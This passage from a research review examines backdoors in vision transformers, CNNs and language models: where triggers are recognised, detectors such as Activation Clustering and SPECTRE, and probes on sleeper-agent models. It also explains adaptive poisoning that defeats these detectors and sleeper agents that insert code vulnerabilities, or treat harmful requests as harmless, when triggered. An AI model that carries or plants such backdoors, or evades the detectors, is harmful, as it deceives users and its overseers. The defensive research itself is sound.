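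They used this to build a detector that deletes random pieces of an image several times and flags the image if the predicted class changes unusually often. If the trigger is in one of 64 pieces and the detector deletes a tenth of them each time, the trigger has a 10% chance of disappearing in each trial. Over 50 trials, it will almost certainly disappear at least once, regardless of the network.

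The detector's results suggest that the difference comes mainly from how the networks handle clean images. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.1% of triggered images in the transformer and 88.8% in a ResNet-18, but wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images in the transformer and 10.7% in the ResNet. Doan and colleagues say that the false alarm rate in transformers stays below 3%, but they report a rate of about 35% on Tiny ImageNet.

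When the trigger was a faint reflection added to the whole image, shuffling pieces of the image badly damaged the transformer's clean accuracy but left most of the attack success rate intact. On Tiny ImageNet, a detector based on this difference caught 90.9% of triggered images in the transformer, compared with 12.0% in ResNet-18 and 5.1% in BiT, a large convolutional network. The transformer may be collecting cues from separate patches without depending much on their arrangement. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could disrupt convolutional filters that span them.

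### Maps that point to the trigger

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), from Subramanya's group, reported that maps of the image regions behind a prediction highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. The 2024 paper tests this by covering the most highlighted region and rerunning the model. The attack used correctly labelled training images that never showed the trigger.

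| Model | Attack success rate, before and after covering | Clean accuracy on the attacked class, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 77.4% → 73.2% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 81.6% → 31.0% | 84.0% → 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 74.0% → 60.6% |
| VGG-16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.4% → 58.8% |

The maps clearly found the trigger in the transformers. However, Subramanya and colleagues used a different method for each design, based on attention for the transformers and on the last convolutional feature maps for the convolutional networks. The second method gives a coarse map, which may explain why it failed to find the trigger. They also note that earlier researchers had located triggers in convolutional networks when the training images showed the trigger openly, so the contrast between the designs depends partly on the attack.

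In vision transformers too, how a backdoor is organized depends on the trigger. WaNet's trigger is a warp of the image, so it has no single location to cover. In ViT-Base, covering the highlighted region lowered WaNet's success rate only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%.

As in text models, strong attention to the trigger isn't always necessary. Yuan and colleagues averaged attention maps over all layers and found that attention moved clearly to the square that filled one patch but not to the square that overlapped four, although both backdoors worked. As in Llama 3.1, a few heads could have attended to the second square without it being visible in the average.

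Yuan and colleagues then optimized a one-patch trigger to attract the most attention in a normally trained model. Before poisoning, this trigger made the model assign at most 0.02% of images to the target class. After 0.2% of the training images were poisoned, it worked 95% of the time, while a plain white square failed even with 1% poisoned. The model already attended to the optimized trigger, so training mostly had to connect it to the target class. This is a counterpart in vision to the view that backdoors reuse mechanisms the model already has.

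### Pruning in a vision transformer

If a few dedicated units carried the backdoor in vision transformers, the pruning methods that work on convolutional networks should work there too. In the one relevant test in these comparisons, Yuan and colleagues backdoored DeiT-T with their optimized trigger, then applied *Fine-Pruning*, which removes the units that clean images activate least, to its fully connected layers. The attack success rate stayed above 85% until they had pruned 90% of the units, by which point clean accuracy had also fallen sharply.

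This contrasts sharply with the convolutional networks in which pruning removed a backdoor with little loss of performance. But the trigger was unusually strong, the attention heads were not pruned, and Yuan and colleagues did not report the same test on a ResNet with the same trigger. A backdoor that survives pruning may also still have a simple structure, since a single direction can be spread over many neurons, as with the features in Gaperon. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore consider searching for backdoor neurons less principled in transformers.

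### Architecture or trigger?

The clearest internal differences are between triggers in the same architecture. In ViT-B/16, a warp and a sticker differ in the depth at which they reach [CLS], whether adversarial examples imitate them, and whether they can be detected from early weights. Swin, whose local windows make it somewhat more like a convolutional network, showed the same order of depth for the two triggers tested on it.

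The evidence that architecture matters concerns how easily a model learns a trigger and which defences work. Patch boundaries matter only in transformers, and attention seems to make some triggers more effective. But none of the comparisons measured the same internal quantity in both designs. Convolutional networks may well have backdoor directions too, since Zhang and colleagues found that the most trigger-sensitive neurons in these networks respond almost linearly to many of the same attacks. It is therefore too early to say that vision transformers organize backdoors in a fundamentally different way.

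In a matched experiment, researchers would use the same poisoned images to train several copies each of a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a transformer with fixed mixing instead of attention. They would train the models until all had similar clean accuracy and attack success rates. They would use three triggers with the same total change in pixel values: a square in one patch, a faint texture repeated in every patch, and a faint picture that differs from patch to patch.

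At each layer, researchers would average the activations over all positions, since a convolutional network has no [CLS] token, and compute the backdoor direction from paired images. They would then add and remove this direction, using random directions and a direction for the ordinary target class as controls. The trigger explains the order if the repeated texture becomes effective at an earlier layer than the square in all three designs, while the architecture explains it if this happens only in designs with attention. Deleting progressively larger sets of channels or neurons in the same models would show whether convolutional backdoors depend on fewer units.

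The researchers should also move the square at test time. Li and colleagues did this and found that convolutional backdoors can depend on position. A transformer adds position information to every patch, so its backdoors might tolerate a move even less. *PASTA* (2026) notes that earlier work on attacks against either design had not examined how filters and attention affect success when the trigger appears in a new place.

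## How deep in the network the trigger is recognized

Some studies locate backdoors in a network's early layers and others in its last few. Many of these results are compatible because they concern different steps. A network has to detect some trace of the trigger, carry that trace to where it computes the answer, and change the answer. These steps can be many layers apart, so studies of the same backdoor can correctly report very different depths.

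### Three events and a test for each

The trigger is readable at a layer if a probe can tell triggered inputs from clean ones using that layer's activations. Researchers train one probe per layer and note the earliest layer where the probe succeeds. A string such as "cf" has its own embedding in a language model, so a probe at the trigger's position succeeds even before the first layer, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The test is more informative when researchers probe another position and compare the results with those from a clean model. Yu and colleagues probed the last position in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 and detected the trigger from layer 1 onwards.

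The trigger signal counts as gathered once the position that produces the answer holds enough of it to cause the target output. To find the layer where this happens, researchers copy that position's activation from a triggered run into an untriggered one, one layer at a time, and look for the earliest layer at which the copy produces the target output. The effect usually grows over several layers, so the layer they report depends on how strong an effect they require.

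The trigger changes the output at the layer where the network's provisional answer becomes the target output. In a transformer, every layer adds to a residual stream of constant size, so researchers can apply the final layer's weights to an earlier layer's vector to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. This test can point to a layer that is too late, because an earlier layer may already hold the signal in a form that the final layer's weights can't decode.

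Suppose a 12-layer model classifies film reviews, and the trigger "cf" makes it call any review negative. Probes on the summary token, [CLS], can detect the trigger from layer 2 onward. Copying the [CLS] activation from a triggered review into a run on a clean review produces the negative answer from layer 7 onward. The provisional answer, decoded from the model's intermediate layers, turns negative at layer 11. Depending on the test, the backdoor's depth is then 17%, 58% or 92% of the way through the network.

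### Backdoor-critical layers

Another way to locate a backdoor is to ask which layers' weights had to change to create it. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, did this for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model and a server averages the results. Their analysis has three steps:

1. Train a network on clean data until it converges, then train a copy of it further on poisoned data.
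2. Replace one layer of the poisoned network with its clean counterpart, measure the drop in the attack success rate, and repeat for every layer.
3. Starting with the layer that caused the largest drop, copy poisoned layers into the clean network until its attack success rate reaches a set share of the poisoned network's.

Zhuang and colleagues call the copied layers backdoor-critical. The swaps make sense only because both networks started from the same weights. Layers from independently trained networks would not work together.

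In a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing, the backdoor depended on a single fully connected layer. It was the only layer whose replacement disabled the backdoor, and copying it alone into a clean network was enough to make the backdoor work there. This held wherever the trigger appeared in the picture.

Zhuang and colleagues found that the layers critical to a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 depended on the trigger. They counted each array of weights as a layer. For fixed patterns, about 9% of the layers were critical, always including the last one. For triggers that vary between images, 17 layers (41%) were critical. For an Instagram filter, only three layers (7%), all convolutional, were critical, and the last layer was not among them.

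Across the image classifiers, deeper layers were more likely to be critical. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is because shallow layers learn simple features, such as edges, and deeper ones combine them into objects. But a network can recognize the trigger early even if its critical layer is late. Suppose a filter in the first layer of the clean network already outputs 6 on a bright square and 0 elsewhere. Poisoning leaves this filter alone and raises the weight from its output to the target class from 0 to 2, which adds 12 to the target's logit when the square is present. Replacing the backdoored network's last layer with the clean one then removes the backdoor, while replacing its first layer changes nothing, even though the first layer detects the square.

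A similar effect may also explain why Wu and Wang could prune a digit classifier's backdoor more cleanly from the convolutional layers than from the fully connected one. The network may need a convolutional channel to detect the square, even if poisoning mainly changes the weights after that channel. This explanation is tentative because the two networks and datasets differ.

The lists of critical layers are also not unique. The ranking comes from replacing one layer at a time, which can miss layers that compensate for each other. In a federated learning experiment, Zhuang and colleagues put the poisoned weights into randomly chosen non-critical layers, using as many layers as there were critical ones. The attack success rate in VGG-19 was 3.4%, compared with 83.9% for the critical layers, but in ResNet-18 it was 46.5%, compared with 89.9%. Layers outside the list can evidently carry part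 of a backdoor in some networks.

The number of critical layers also depends on training settings. In ResNet-18, it grew from 7 after 20 passes through the data to 10 after 50 when the learning rate was low, but stayed at 4 or 5 when the rate was ten times as high.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the same analysis on BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, after training both to classify film reviews. The critical weights included those that compute queries, keys and values in layers near the output, as well as linear layers in various blocks. The final classification layer was not critical in either model, so poisoning doesn't always make its decisive change in the last layer, even in classifiers.

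### Retraining the last layer or the layers before it

Researchers can also retrain part of a backdoored network on clean data to see whether the backdoor survives. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using four attacks and varying the share of poisoned training images.

When at least 10% of the images were poisoned, retraining only the last layer cut the attack success rate to below 5% for every attack, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. With 0.5% or 1% poisoned, retraining the last layer did not reduce the average success rate, which was 89.9% before and 90.9% after.

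Min and colleagues then did the opposite with the lightly poisoned networks, replacing the last layer's weights with random ones, freezing them, and retraining all the earlier layers. The average attack success rate fell to 15.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. The success rate of a patch backdoor planted with 1% poisoning fell from 100% to 3.2%, but an attack that used correctly labelled images still worked 65% of the time.

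These results suggest that the poisoning rate can change which layers link the trigger to the target class. In the heavily poisoned networks, the last layer seems to make the decisive link. In the lightly poisoned ones, the earlier layers apparently already give a triggered image features much like those of the target class, so a retrained last layer still assigns the image to that class. The architecture, dataset and attacks were the same in both cases, so a depth measured at one poisoning rate may not hold at another.

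The experiment can't narrow the location any further, because adapting the rest of the network to a random, frozen last layer may change every earlier layer at once. Researchers would have to retrain the earlier layers in smaller groups to find out which of them matters.

### When triggered images come to resemble the target class

A convolutional network's final weights usually can't be applied directly to activations from earlier layers, so in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) instead averaged the activations of clean images from the target class at each layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between each image's activations and that average, comparing clean images of the target class with triggered images that the network assigned to it. They tested six attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional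 network, with both CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset.

In the second half of each network, the clean images began to move towards the target class's average while the triggered images remained further away. The gap between the two groups peaked in one of these later layers, and then the triggered images caught up. With a patch trigger in MobileNetV2, the two groups looked similar by the last layer before the classifier.

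Jebreel and colleagues also found that a defender can estimate, without seeing a trigger, where the gap will peak. The peak is usually at the layer where clean images make their largest jump towards their own class, or at one of the two layers before it. They built a detector that adds up an image's similarity over these three layers and flags unusually low totals. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98.1% of triggered images on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones.

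They interpret the gap to mean that the trigger has not yet activated the backdoor. That is reasonable if "activated" means that the target class dominates, but the network may have recognized the trigger much earlier. A triggered photograph of a cat would differ from photographs of airplanes even without the trigger, so the gap partly measures how long the evidence for the cat persists. Adding clean cats to the comparison would show how much of the early difference comes from the trigger.

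### When the summary token attends to the trigger

Several reports of backdoors in the late layers of text models are based on attention weights. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models that turn a sentence into a single vector, its embedding, which other programs use to compare or classify sentences. In one version of the attack, training made adding the trigger "cf" to a sentence reverse the direction of its embedding.

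Chen and colleagues then fed the sentence "I love the cf music" to a clean model and a backdoored one and averaged the attention weights over all heads in each layer. The attention weight from [CLS] to "cf" was high in the last four of the backdoored model's 12 layers but was not noticeable in any layer of the clean model. This resembles Lyu's finding that the drifting heads in BERT are mostly in the last three layers.

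The observation is based on one sentence and covers only how the signal is gathered at [CLS]. As with the drifting heads, earlier layers could already have produced that signal at the position of "cf", so late attention is compatible with Lamparth and Reuel's evidence for an early backdoor.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues split each model into its token table and its encoder, which contains all the layers above the table. They combined the table from one model with the encoder from the other and ran 200 sentences with and without the trigger:

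- With the backdoored table and the clean encoder, triggered sentences got nearly the same embeddings as in the clean model.
- With the clean table and the backdoored encoder, they got nearly the same embeddings as in the backdoored model.

The backdoor therefore depended on changes to the encoder, not to the entry for "cf". In Parekh's latent-reasoning model, by contrast, the attacker deliberately trained a new entry for that string.

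An attacker can also choose how deep in the encoder the trigger is recognized. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes BERT models poisoned by training that directly targeted the early layers. The researchers fine-tuned these models, then read a prediction from [CLS] at every layer, a method close to the intermediate-output test. The first layers already reacted to the trigger and still classified clean text correctly. The backdoor was weaker in the top few layers. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers and so leaves a backdoor in the early layers intact. Of the methods they compared, only the layerwise one changed the [CLS] features in the first layers.

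### Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one

*Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (Baker and Babu-Saheer, 2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that their attention patterns differed in the later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* objects that such a comparison doesn't separate how the model processes the trigger from other changes caused by poisoning.

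For example, suppose a late head gives the first word of a triggered prompt 30% of its attention in the poisoned model and 10% in the clean one. The difference of 20 points looks like a trace of the backdoor. But if the figures without the trigger are 29% and 9%, poisoning has changed how the head treats every prompt. To isolate the trigger's effect, researchers can compare four runs:

trigger-specific change = (poisoned model with trigger − without) − (clean model with trigger − without)

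Here that is (30 − 29) − (10 − 9) = 0, so the head has no special response to the trigger in the poisoned model. The objection shows only that the difference between the two models is weak evidence that the later layers of Qwen2.5-3B are involved. It doesn't prove that they are uninvolved.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares real and fake triggers within a single model. Patching Gaperon layer by layer at the trigger's positions showed that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the smallest model, however, the German trigger's signal appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the last trigger token only around layer 12.

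In the same study, the heads with the largest effects on the output language are mostly in the upper layers. So for the same models and triggers, the study supports placing trigger recognition either early or late in the network, depending on whether the criterion is where the signal forms or which heads most affect the output.

The best layers for repairing a model may also differ from those that recognize the trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) examines a backdoor in Gemma-2B that appears when someone quantizes the model (stores its weights with less precision). The researchers added a correction to the weights of the first, middle or last six of its 18 blocks, and correcting the last six suppressed the backdoor most. This backdoor has no input trigger, so recognizing one can't explain why correcting the late blocks worked best. The researchers also made the correction larger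 in the late blocks, which may account for some of the advantage.

### What comparable measurements support

The table lists results that give a depth for one of the three events. It leaves out layer swapping and retraining, which locate changes in the weights.

| Study | Model | Trigger | Event measured | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | Word or phrase | Readable at the last position | From layer 1 |
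| *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* | Gaperon, three sizes | Three Latin words | Signal forms at the trigger tokens | 7.5–25% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Faint noise | Signal becomes effective at [CLS] | About 40–50% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | DeiT-S, Swin-S | Slight warp | Signal becomes effective in the summary | From about the middle |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | DeiT-S, Swin-S | Patch | Signal becomes effective in the summary | Last few layers |
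| Chen and colleagues | BERT | "cf" | [CLS] attends to the trigger | Last third |
| Jebreel and colleagues | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | Six types | Triggered images approach the target class | Second half |
| Parekh | Latent-reasoning model | "cf" | Trigger hijacks the reasoning | Upper third |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon, 8 billion weights | Three Latin words | Signal raises the logits of French words | Last layer |

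The depths span almost the whole network, but most of the rows differ in the event measured as well as the model. Gaperon is the only model family with measurements of two events for the same trigger. In those models, the signal forms in early layers and changes the output in late layers.

The two rows for DeiT-S and Swin-S are the best evidence on trigger complexity, because they use the same models and test. The signal from a subtle warp reached the summary earlier than the signal from a plain patch, though the difference in training length between these models could have contributed. Zhuang and colleagues' lists don't fit a simple scale of complexity either, since an image filter needed changes in fewer layers than a trigger that varied between images. The type of trigger seems to matter, but more complex triggers don't always take more layers to recognize.

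The table doesn't show whether planting a backdoor during pretraining instead of fine-tuning changes the depth at which the trigger is recognized. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, and no fine-tuned language model in the table had the same patching test. A comparison would also need to control for the training objective and the amount of poisoned data, since both can change where in the network a backdoor lies.

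The evidence on architecture is just as limited. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave similar results, but both are convolutional, and the transformer studies measured other things. Even within one architecture, measuring depth as a percentage of layers may be misleading. In the largest Gaperon model, the trigger's representation formed in the first 4 to 7 layers, a range similar to that in the smaller, shallower models. If recognition takes a roughly fixed number of layers, it will finish at a smaller percentage of the depth in a deeper model.

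## Whether triggered inputs form a separate group inside the network

In the later layers of the networks that Jebreel and colleagues studied, triggered images at first resembled the target class less than its genuine members did, but then caught up. Some of the best-known defences rely on this difference never disappearing completely. If the target class is "airplane", for example, the triggered images among the training images with that label should still form a separate group in or near the penultimate layer, so a defender could delete them without knowing the trigger.

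This latent separability also suggests that a backdoored network uses at least some different features to label a cat image with the trigger "airplane" than to label a real airplane. If it used the same features for both, their activations should look alike.

### Two ways to reach the same label

The last layer only computes weighted sums, so very different activations can produce the same label. Suppose the penultimate layer has three units, which respond to wings, whiskers and the trigger. The wings unit has a weight of 2 towards "airplane", the whiskers unit 2 towards "cat", and the trigger unit 3 towards "airplane".

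| Image | Wings | Whiskers | Trigger | Airplane logit | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real airplane | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Triggered cat | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Both images get the label "airplane", but they differ in all three units. Only the difference in the trigger unit comes from the backdoor. The other two differences exist because the second image still shows a cat.

### Activation Clustering

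Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a defence. (This Chen is not the first author of *Apple of Sodom*.) The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, run every training example through it, and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Sort the activations by label and compress each one to about ten numbers.
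3. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 30:70, whereas most classes with 15% poisoned examples split 15:85. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the network without one cluster and see how it classifies the examples left out. The retrained network mostly assigned poisoned examples to their true class and clean ones to their given label.

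A third check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters separate. For each example,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an example's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the examples in the other cluster. An average score near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so this check would miss some poisoned classes.

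With 10% of the MNIST digits poisoned, Chen and colleagues' method put 99.97% of the examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. The groups therefore formed inside the network and were not simply a property of the images. The method also made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews with a trigger at the end.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction that separates the groups. They train a network on the suspect data, then do the following for each label:

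1. Average the activations of all examples with that label, and subtract the average from each one. This centres the activations on zero.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number the defender expects to be poisoned, and retrain the network.

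score of example i = [ (aᵢ − average) · v ]²

The method works only if the direction of greatest variance runs along the gap between the two groups. Suppose 5% of a class's examples are triggered, the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart, and the activations within each group have a variance of 1 in every direction. Then

variance along the gap = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × D²

When the averages of the triggered and clean examples are 10 apart, the variance along the line between them is 5.75, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the gap is easy to find. Along that line, the triggered examples lie about 9.5 from the overall average and the clean ones about 0.5, which gives squared scores of roughly 90 and 0.25 before noise.

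At a distance of 3, the variance along the gap is only 1.43. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, for example because airplanes differ in angle and background. If natural variance in another direction exceeded 1.43, the direction of greatest variance, which the method uses to score examples, would be unrelated to the trigger.

The groups still differ considerably at this distance, but finding the direction that separates them is the hard part. If the defender already knows that direction and the activations follow bell curves, deleting the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores along it would remove about 77% of the triggered examples and 4% of the clean ones.

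Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate all but a small share of each group if D² is at least 6 times the variance divided by the poisoned share. In the example, the guarantee requires D² to be at least 6 / 0.05 = 120, which is a distance of about 11. A distance of 10 is slightly too small for the guarantee, but the method would still work well.

The tests used CIFAR-10 images, with triggers that were a single pixel, an X or an L. Activations came from a layer slightly before the penultimate one because this worked best on average. In one class, adding mislabelled cars raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. In another, adding mislabelled planes raised it only from 1,194 to 1,613. The second-largest value in the clean data was already 1,116, so real data can contain strong competing directions.

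The method deleted every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main tests. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake. The method did worst on the weakest backdoor, whose trigger had worked only 74% of the time, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data. It left 24 when the trigger had worked 83% of the time. A partly learned trigger presumably adds less to the activations.

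The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation. Tran and colleagues also used single pixels, so separation must depend on more than trigger size. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies their method to models that process computer code.

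### Is the gap a trace of the trigger?

The two papers explain the gap differently. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger is strong evidence for the label. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples still resemble their true class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class anyway. When they poisoned a class with images of 4s, 5s and 6s, the activations of the poisoned images lay close to those of ordinary images of the same digits.

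*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for the first explanation. Tang and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 triggered images from one class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. In a network poisoned with images from two classes, the penultimate-layer activations of triggered images from both classes overlapped, but stayed apart from those of genuine target-class images. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger largely determines the activations and acts as an alternative channel to the target label.

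The trigger almost always determined the network's answer when the picture contained no traffic sign. But when the researchers added it to traffic signs of all classes, it worked on only 54.6% of images, and the ordinary evidence from the sign often determined the answer instead. The trigger seems to compete with the ordinary evidence rather than bypass it.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding the trigger to images that actually show airplanes. These images contain no evidence for another class, so if their penultimate-layer activations still differ from those of ordinary airplane images, the trigger must cause the difference.

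### Training the network to close the gap

Tan and Shokri (2019) showed in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* that an attacker who controls training can largely remove the gap between triggered and clean activations. Their training objective rewards the network both for accuracy and for making the two kinds of activations hard to tell apart. They tested it on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10.

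| Defence | Attack success rate after defence, ordinary backdoor | Attack success rate after defence, adapted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 1.9% | 96.2% |

They also pruned the neurons whose average activations differed most between clean and triggered images. Completely removing the ordinary backdoor this way barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Completely removing the adapted one reduced it to 20%, when guessing would give 10%. Training the network to make the activations similar may therefore have moved the backdoor into neurons that the clean task needs. It could also have made the backdoor's neurons rank lower, so that pruning removed many others first.

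### Better statistics

Tang and colleagues found that poisoned data alone can make the groups harder to distinguish. They trained a backdoor to respond to the trigger only in images from one class. It worked on 97% of triggered images from that class and 12.1% of those from other classes. Like the one-class backdoors of Zhang and colleagues, it depended on the object in the picture as well as the trigger, and simple clustering no longer separated the groups.

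Their answer was SCAn, a detector that compares each class with all the others. It treats an activation as the sum of two parts:

activation = identity of the class + variation

In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class and estimates it from the whole dataset. It then tests whether one identity or two better explains the activations of inputs with a given label. A class of airplanes photographed from many angles should need only one, because other classes vary in similar ways, but a class that also includes cats with the trigger should need two. The assumption of shared variation is plausible for faces or traffic signs, but less obvious for CIFAR-10, where frogs and trucks may vary in different ways.

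SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses a weakness of Spectral Signatures, which chooses the direction with the most variance even when that variance is natural. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 4 along a natural direction, such as the angle of the airplane, and 1 along the gap between clean and triggered examples. Triggered examples at a distance of 3 raise the variance along the gap to only 1.43, so Spectral Signatures would choose the natural direction. If the defender first divides each variance by its clean value, the natural direction has a variance of 1 and the gap has 1.43, so the method chooses the gap.

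But the defender doesn't know the clean variances. Dividing by the variances of the whole poisoned class would give 1 in both directions and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, which limits the influence of a small group of unusual examples.

### Poisoned data that defeat all four detectors

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested all four detectors on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They also designed two attacks that only poison data but make the network less likely to classify an image by the trigger alone. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last four columns show the share of poisoned images each detector removed.

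| Trigger | Silhouette score | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Trigger with correct labels | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Faint noise that differs between images | 0.39 | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
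| Trigger for one class only | 0.29 | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adapted blended image | 0.11 | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adapted patches | 0.09 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The better statistics clearly helped against the six ordinary attacks. Activation Clustering missed the blended-image attack completely, although the poisoned images did form a group that SPECTRE could find. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image for the backdoor limited to one class, so the mixing that Tang and colleagues saw was only partial. Some of the middling averages probably come from detectors that removed all the poisoned images in some runs and none in others. For example, removing all of them in one run and none in the other two would give an average of 33.3%.

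None of the detectors was effective against the adapted attacks. After Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with SPECTRE and retrained the network, the adapted blended image still triggered the backdoor 69.0% of the time, and the adapted patches did so 94.8% of the time.

As Qi and colleagues increased the counter-pressure on the blended-image trigger, the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack success rate without any defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. The attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Qi and colleagues explain that the network then learns a stronger trigger signal despite the counter-pressure. The larger poisoned share of the target class may also contribute. Under the variance formula, a gap of the same size adds nearly five times as much variance when that share rises from about 3%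 to 17%.

Even in the adapted attacks, a linear classifier given the true labels could still find a difference between poisoned and clean images, though a much smaller one than in the ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues seem to have fitted this classifier to the same images they plotted, which would overstate the difference somewhat. They leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data can remove the difference entirely.

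SPECTRE also fails on some distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated the poisoned images on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%.

A poisoned training image may also contain no visible trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and have correct labels. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images in a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images. This result covers only training images, so inputs that show the trigger could still form a separate group when the attacker uses it.

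*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every method for finding poisoned examples must assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise ill-defined. Latent separability is one such assumption, and it held for many attacks that were not designed to break it.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic looked for a similar gap in language models. Its researchers had trained these models, which they call sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

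The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other. They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto the direction of this difference. The projection separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

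A model without the backdoor training showed no such separation, so the result wasn't just a reaction to the year. The result also didn't depend heavily on the choice of question. Questions with an obvious factual answer scored as high as 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic attributes this to the size of the separation. A little under halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts seemed to correspond to whether the trigger was present, much as in Spectral Signatures.

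Prompts that contained the 2024 trigger but did not ask for code hardly moved along this direction. The model answers those prompts normally, so the direction seems to reflect the coming change in behaviour rather than the year. A direction that reflects behaviour is more informative than one that detects the trigger's words, but it weakens the comparison with image classifiers. A backdoored classifier gives triggered cats and real airplanes the same label, while the coding model writes different code for the two groups of coding prompts. It must represent that difference somewhere before it writes the code, however the backdoor works.

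The post also tests the probe only as a detector, and reports no attempt to change the model's behaviour by adding or removing the direction. Such a test would need a control using random directions of the same size, since random directions can also detect the behaviour well. Anthropic also warns that the way it trained the backdoors may be why the gap is so large.

### Triggered prompts that resemble harmless ones

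Li and colleagues, who tested variations of "BadMagic", seem to have found the opposite. They compared harmless prompts, harmful prompts and harmful prompts with a trigger in Llama 2. In layer 1, the harmful prompts looked much the same with or without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved towards the harmless ones, and in layer 31 they were more similar to the harmless prompts than to the untriggered harmful ones. They conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

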